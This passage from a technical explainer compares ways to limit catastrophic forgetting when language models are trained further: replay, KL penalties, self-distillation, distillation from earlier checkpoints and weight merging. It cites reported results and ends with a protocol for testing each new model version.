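Retraining takes the most compute because it repeats earlier work. If the old set has 800,000 samples, like DeepSeek's, and the new one has 50,000, one pass over both uses 17 times as many examples as one pass over the new data alone. The developer must then repeat any RL that followed. The extra compute can be worthwhile with SFT, since Zhu, Jin and colleagues got far better results from mixed SFT than from SFT in stages. With GRPO, staged training did at least as well on most of their tests, so there is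 little reason to start again.

People who adapt a released model rarely have this choice, because most developers keep their training data private. They have to train the current model further and protect its skills in some other way.

### Replay with and without the old data

In replay, the developer keeps some examples from earlier training stages and makes them a fixed share of every new batch. A share of 6.25% prevented nearly all the extra loss in Sheikh's gentler tests. Replay uses compute on old examples, which the developer must still have.

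If the old data are unavailable, a developer can generate a substitute from the model. Ding and Wang (2025), in *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, did this before training Llama-3-70B-Instruct on medical questions. They gave the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and it continued with a plausible request. They collected 100,000 requests this way and sampled nine answers to each, three each from Llama, GPT-4 and a large Qwen model. The three models then scored all nine answers, and the researchers kept the best one. The resulting pairs made up 83% of the training mix, and the rest was medical data.

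| General data in the mix | Average of four general tests | Hard mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, before medical training | 39.0 | 23.3 |
| Best public dataset | 38.8 | 22.3 |
| Worst public dataset | 35.9 | 15.4 |
| Rebuilt, one unfiltered Llama answer per request | 38.8 | 23.1 |
| Rebuilt, best of nine answers | 39.2 | 23.3 |

The choice of replay data mattered most for mathematics. Llama's own unfiltered answers preserved nearly all of the mathematics score, so the larger committee of models added little. But Ding and Wang report no run on medical data alone, which would show how much the model forgets without replay. They also give no medical scores, so the effect of replay on the new skill is unknown. Llama-3 does not write long reasoning traces, whereas a developer of a reasoning model would need to include them when sampling replay answers.

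*On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes an attempt to teach Qwen3-8B the contents of internal documents without weakening its ability to follow instructions. The company mixed the documents with public chat requests and Qwen3-8B's own answers to them. Training on the documents alone lowered the IFEval instruction-following score from 85% to 45% and produced 43% accuracy on questions about the documents. With 30% chat data, the IFEval score fell only to 79%, but accuracy on the document questions was 36%.

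No mixture kept the original IFEval score, and even training on chat data alone lowered it. Answers from Qwen3-8B preserved chat skills better than answers from the larger Qwen3-32B, which supports replaying a model's own outputs. With LoRA, the model learned less about the documents and still lost some of its earlier behaviour.

### A penalty for moving away

A KL penalty adds distance from the starting model to the loss. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the starting model, runs both models on the same text and penalises differences in their token probabilities. For SFT, the loss at one token is

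$$L = -\ln \pi(y^*) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi),$$

where y* is the target token, π₀ is the starting model, π is the model in training and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This loss is lowest when

$$\pi(y^*) = \frac{1+\lambda\,\pi_0(y^*)}{1+\lambda}.$$

Suppose the starting model gives the target token a probability of 1%. The best solution raises this to 91% when λ is 0.1, 77% when λ is 0.3, and about 51% when λ is 1. The penalty therefore limits learning most when the starting model gives the target token a low probability.

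*Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, An and colleagues, 2026) tested this penalty on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with questions about news from after its training cutoff. With the penalty set to 0.1, the model learned about as much as with plain SFT, and at 0.3 or more it learned much less. The test did not measure older skills, so it doesn't show whether the penalty helps preserve them.

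In the RL experiments described earlier, a penalty usually had little effect on forgetting, though it could make training steadier. One likely reason is that a penalty on new-task prompts does not directly constrain the model's answers to other prompts.

### Training on the model's own versions of solutions

Developers can also change the training texts so that learning them alters the model less. If the new problems have checkable answers, developers can train the model on its own correct solutions and resample those solutions on each pass, as in Chen and colleagues' Iterative-SFT.

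If the new data consist of solutions the model didn't write, the developer can have the model rewrite them and use the rewritten versions for SFT. The developer gives the model each question with its solution and asks for a response of its own. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on requests that call for a software tool. Training on rewritten solutions gave better tool-use accuracy than training on the originals, but it did worse than a method that samples new answers throughout training.

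Even training a model on a fixed dataset of its own outputs can cause drift. Thinking Machines Lab ran SFT on Qwen3-32B with its own unfiltered samples, and its IFEval score fell at every practical learning rate. The company's explanation is that a finite batch rarely matches the model's probabilities exactly. If a model is equally likely to write either of two words, a batch with 32 such choices divides evenly only 14% of the time. Each uneven batch moves the model slightly, so the stored samples gradually become off-policy.

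Resampling takes generation time and requires a way to check the results. It also requires a model that can already solve some of the problems or rewrite a solution without introducing mistakes.

### Self-distillation from a demonstration

Shenfeld and colleagues propose self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which still samples new answers but needs no reward. It uses two copies of the model, a student that is given only the question and a teacher that is also given a worked demonstration.

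1. The student writes an answer to the question.
2. The teacher reads that answer and gives its own probabilities for each next token.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
4. The teacher's weights move a small step towards the student's.

For question x and demonstration c, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x,c)\big),$$

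where θ stands for the student's weights and φ for the teacher's. In practice, the researchers got better results by reversing the two models inside the KL at each token, while still using answers that the student had written. The slow teacher update also mattered. A frozen teacher held back learning, and using the current student as the teacher made training unstable.

The method relies on a teacher that is better than the student but close to it. On the tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the requests without a demonstration and 100% with one, which contains the correct call. The teacher's reverse KL from the starting model was 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for a model trained with SFT on the demonstrations.

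The researchers trained a separate model on each of three tasks. Each cell gives accuracy on the new task, then the average across six older tests, both in percent.

| Training | Science | Tool use | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 32.1 / 65.5 | 42.9 / 65.5 | 30.1 / 65.5 |
| SFT | 66.2 / 53.4 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 35.5 / 60.2 |
| SFT, then repair | 66.0 / 60.2 | 63.1 / 63.7 | 35.6 / 62.6 |
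| DFT | 54.8 / 60.2 | 64.2 / 60.8 | 36.2 / 64.0 |
| SDFT | 70.2 / 64.5 | 70.6 / 65.4 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

DFT reweights the SFT examples so that they behave more like the model's own samples, and distillation from the starting model is used to repair forgetting. SDFT produced the largest gains on every task and lowered the average score on earlier skills by at most one point. However, IFEval, one of the scores in that average, fell from 74.3% to 66.8% after science training. SFT lowered it to 35.3%.

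The comparison may make SFT look somewhat worse than it is, because the researchers chose the settings for each method that scored best in validation on the new task, regardless of forgetting. Joshi and colleagues later found SFT settings that caused far less forgetting in some cases.

A further test trained a reasoning model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, on medical examples without reasoning traces. SFT lowered its medical accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its average response from 4,612 tokens to 3,273. SDFT raised accuracy to 43.7%, with an average response of 4,180 tokens. In SDFT, the student learned from a teacher that still reasoned in the usual way, so the short demonstrations did not teach it to stop reasoning. This is encouraging for training on new data without traces, though the test did not measure the model's older reasoning skills.

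SDFT took about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long. It can also teach the student odd habits, such as beginning an answer with "Based on the text" when there is no text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss suppressed these habits.

### Self-distillation without sampling

Zhu, An and colleagues tried to avoid the cost of sampling. In their method, Gold-Conditioned Distillation (GCD), the teacher again sees the demonstration, but both copies of the model predict the demonstration's own tokens. For a demonstration y* of T tokens, the loss is

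$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x,y^*,y^*_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y^*_{<t})\big).$$

SFT trains the model to predict only the demonstration's next token. GCD also trains it to give some probability to alternatives that are plausible under the teacher's distribution, such as "mass" where the demonstration has "weight". The table shows accuracy on the new task, followed by the average across five older tests.

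| Model and new task | Before | SFT | SDFT | GCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, tool use | 34.0 / 64.4 | 60.8 / 59.7 | 55.7 / 61.7 | 66.3 / 59.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, tool use | 36.1 / 62.0 | 62.9 / 57.0 | 60.8 / 60.4 | 71.1 / 57.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, tool use | 52.6 / 66.0 | 66.0 / 64.0 | 35.1 / 66.0 | 67.0 / 64.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, tool use | 55.7 / 63.6 | 62.9 / 60.8 | 63.9 / 59.1 | 65.0 / 61.2 |
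| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, news | 1.5 / 64.4 | 36.8 / 57.4 | 10.3 / 59.7 | 38.0 / 57.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, news | 1.0 / 62.0 | 35.5 / 54.7 | 7.8 / 57.6 | 38.8 / 54.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, news | 0.3 / 66.0 | 48.3 / 60.5 | 5.8 / 65.1 | 45.8 / 61.9 |

GCD learned more than SFT in six of the seven rows but preserved older skills only slightly better. In the tool-use runs, its average score on older skills was less than a point higher than SFT's. At positions where the teacher's predictions were uncertain, the starting model gave the demonstration's token an average probability of 0.10. SFT raised this to 0.94 and GCD to 0.86, so the two trained models ended up similar. Softer targets seem to do little for retention when the training text was not generated by the model being trained.

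SDFT performs much worse here than in Shenfeld and colleagues' own tests, and Llama's tool-use accuracy fell well below its starting score. Tuning may be part of the reason. Zhu, An and colleagues used the same learning rate for all three methods, while Shenfeld and colleagues chose one for each. For Llama and Qwen3-8B-Base, the rates were also higher than any that Shenfeld and colleagues tried, although these two models were trained with LoRA, which usually needs higher rates.

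### Repairing a loss with an earlier checkpoint

A developer can also let the new training weaken an old skill and restore it afterwards, with the earlier checkpoint as the teacher. Thinking Machines Lab did this after training Qwen3-8B on its documents. The updated model answered general chat requests, and the original Qwen3-8B computed the probability of each token in those answers. Each token's advantage was

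$$A_t = \ln \pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x,y_{<t}) - \ln \pi(y_t \mid x,y_{<t}),$$

and an ordinary RL update did the rest. If the updated model gives a token 40% and the old one gives it 10%, the advantage is about −1.39 and training makes the token less likely. When the two models agree, the advantage is zero.

| Model | Questions about the documents | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
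| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same mixture, then distillation | 41% | 83% |

Distillation recovered four of the six lost points without reducing the model's knowledge of the documents. The company did not report repairing the model that had fallen to 45%, and it did not test mathematics or other long reasoning afterwards.

Shenfeld and colleagues independently tested the same repair after SFT. It recovered 56% of the loss on older tests after science training, 81% after tool-use training and 45% after medical training. Accuracy on the new tasks changed by no more than 0.2 points. Liu and colleagues restored a science skill in a similar way.

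The repair needs the old checkpoint and suitable prompts, but no old answers or reward. It also takes less compute than repeating RL. Thinking Machines Lab trained a base model on mathematics with RL, then distilled the trained model into the original base model. Distillation took seven to ten times fewer steps than the RL run and, by the company's estimate, 50 to 100 times less compute. Most of the work in RL is searching for good solutions, and distillation can skip that search once a teacher has them.

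This also makes distillation attractive for combining specialist models. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), specialist teachers guided Nemotron 3 Ultra token by token on its own answers.

Which skills the repair restores still depends on the prompts. In one test, Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on a single calculus problem for 20 steps and came close to the teacher's score on AIME. A few prompts may therefore be enough within mathematics, but the result is no evidence that a calculus problem would restore instruction following.

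### When the new skill is far from the old model

Every method that samples from the current model depends on that model producing something useful. On the news questions, the student's early answers were mostly wrong, so the teacher's training signal was mostly about how to continue from a wrong answer. SDFT kept the highest average on older tests but never exceeded 11% on the news questions, so its retention may reflect how little it learned.

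Shenfeld and colleagues nevertheless taught a model new facts with SDFT. After training on articles about natural disasters in 2025, the model answered 89% of questions fully correctly, compared with 80% after SFT. They gave the teacher both the article and the answer. Accuracy was 75% when they gave it only the article, and lower still when they gave it only the answer. Zhu, An and colleagues gave the teacher only the answer, which may explain much of the disagreement. A developer who wants to teach facts this way should include the source text in the teacher's prompt.

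Model size also limits the method. On the science task, SDFT scored lower than SFT with a 3B model, but four points higher with a 7B model and seven points higher with a 14B model. The researchers attribute this to smaller models being worse at learning from an example in the prompt. They also found it hard to turn a model that does not reason in writing into one that does, so SDFT is better suited to updating an existing reasoning model than to creating one. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* likewise finds that the best context for a teacher depends on both the student's capacity and the task.

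There is less evidence on how self-distillation compares with RL. Shenfeld and colleagues present SDFT for tasks that have demonstrations but no reward, and report no direct comparison with RL. RL may have an advantage where a reliable reward exists, because it can correct mistakes that the teacher and student share. In Uemura and Suzuki's theory, for example, self-distillation leaves the starting model's routine errors in place. The closest experimental case is Hoy and colleagues' 8B shopping agent, which completed fewer tasks with distillation and a short memory than with GRPO alone and a full history. But GRPO alone did far worse with the same short memory, so the short memory probably caused the shortfall.

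If the model almost never produces the new behaviour, some SFT on text it didn't generate may be unavoidable. Thinking Machines Lab first trained Qwen3-8B on the lab's documents because the model had not been trained on them before, and used on-policy distillation only to restore earlier skills. A developer can likewise accept a larger change to the model and then test whether further training restores the old skills.

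### Averaging the weights of two checkpoints

Merging needs no further training. In its simplest form, the developer takes a weighted average of two checkpoints:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{before}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{after}}.$$

Merging the updated model with the earlier one at α = 0.2 moves each weight a fifth of the way back to its earlier value. This is meant to recover old skills while keeping most of the new ones, but it may not, because a network's output does not change in proportion to its weights.

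Harmon and colleagues tested merging, which averages a model's checkpoints from before and after training, on three seven-billion-parameter models. They compared each merged model with the version after training. Mixing in even a little of the earlier checkpoint made Qwen2.5-Coder worse and OpenThinker3 much worse. Only OpenThinker improved overall, and the gain was slight. It still lost a moderate share of the questions it had answered correctly. They conclude that merging does not reliably reduce forgetting.

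They suggest two reasons. Successful merges in earlier work often combined eight or more models, and these reasoning models may have moved unusually far from their starting points. Neither explanation has been tested directly. Merging takes little enough compute to be practical to try, but the merged model needs the same tests as any other new version.

### Stage order in developers' own pipelines

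Laboratories that train in stages combine several of these methods. *Nemotron-Cascade*, Nvidia's 2025 report on models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, describes two rounds of SFT followed by five rounds of RL. The RL rounds cover human preferences, instruction following, mathematics, programming and software engineering, in that order. The second SFT round adds longer reasoning traces and reuses the general data from the first, which is effectively replay.

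Nvidia tested the models after every stage and reports that later RL stages rarely lowered earlier scores. After all the RL stages, the 8B model scored higher than it had after SFT on all 13 benchmarks for which the report lists a change. The gains ranged from 0.7 points on MMLU to 20.6 on a set of easier programming problems. Because these figures compare only the start and end of RL, they don't show whether a skill improved in one stage and then lost part of that gain in the next.

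According to the same report, the Qwen team first released Qwen3 as a single model with thinking and non-thinking modes, then went back to separate models. The dedicated thinking versions did significantly better than the combined ones in thinking mode. To avoid this regression, Nvidia trained on paired answers to the same general prompts, one with a reasoning trace and one without, and divided each batch of human-preference RL equally between the modes. Nvidia reports that its combined 8B model then reasoned as well as a thinking-only version.

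By the next release, Nvidia was also repairing losses between stages. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) extend the RL to many more domains and acknowledge that scores can fall as the training environments become more complex. For each domain, they use the checkpoint that did best during RL as a teacher for on-policy distillation. Bian and colleagues use a similar idea to consolidate agent checkpoints.

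Human-preference RL came first in the earlier pipeline but now follows the distillation stage. SFT takes place in one stage instead of two, and domains with similar answer formats and little interference share a round of RL. The final 30-billion-parameter model beats another Nvidia model from the same pretrained base on nearly every benchmark, but that comparison covers the whole recipe, so it does not show how much the distillation contributed. The change of order between two releases from one laboratory is a reason not to treat either sequence as a rule.

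### Testing each new version

A developer can check an update with four tests, which together cover most of the failures described so far.

**A developer can compare the two versions question by question.** Both should answer the same questions several times each, with the same prompt and length limit. The developer then counts losses and gains separately, using Harmon and colleagues' correction for multiple-choice tests. Running the old version twice shows how many answers change by chance. Using more questions makes it easier to distinguish a real change from chance. If an update loses 30 answers out of 500 and gains 20, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in five. If it loses 120 out of 2,000 and gains 80, the proportions are the same, but a difference that large would arise by chance less than one time in 100.

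The questions should also test skills that the update did not target, such as refusing harmful requests, recalling facts unaided and finding details in long inputs. Each skill needs its own limit on acceptable losses. An overall average would not have shown the fall in instruction following after SDFT on science.

**Developers should measure forward KL between the previous version and the updated model on the new prompts.** Safe values differ between models and tasks, so the measure works best for comparing candidate updates from the same previous version. If two candidates have learned equally well, developers should test the one with the larger KL more thoroughly, but a low KL is not enough to approve an update.

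Developers should test reasoning both forced, where the prompt opens the reasoning block, and free, where the model has to open it. For each test, they should record accuracy, response length and the share of complete traces.

| Forced accuracy | Free accuracy | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Reasoning has survived this stage |
| Unchanged | Lower | The model no longer starts its traces reliably |
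| Lower | Lower | The traces have become shorter or less accurate |

Opening the block in normal use may be enough to fix the problem in the second row. For the problem in the third row, training the model for a few updates on the previous version's solutions can show whether the skill returns quickly, as it did in Sheikh's experiments. If it doesn't, retraining from the earlier checkpoint makes more sense.

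The weakness of Sheikh's drilled model appeared only after further training. A developer can check for such a weakness in advance by copying each candidate model, running the planned next stage on the copy and repeating the tests. If the full stage takes too much compute, the developer can run a shorter one, but it should use the planned learning rate, which strongly affected the losses in Sheikh's runs.

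A passing test result applies only to the version tested. The next update starts from different weights, and a replay share or learning rate that protected one version may fail on another. Even repeated runs of Sheikh's experiment on one 9B model gave very different losses. The models used in published recipes also change. By June 2026, Thinking Machines Lab had retired the Qwen3 models used in its mathematics experiments and moved that recipe to Qwen3.5-9B, while its instruction-following results were still for Qwen3-8B. Developers therefore need to save every released checkpoint as the baseline for the next comparison and as a possible teacher if a skill needs repair.
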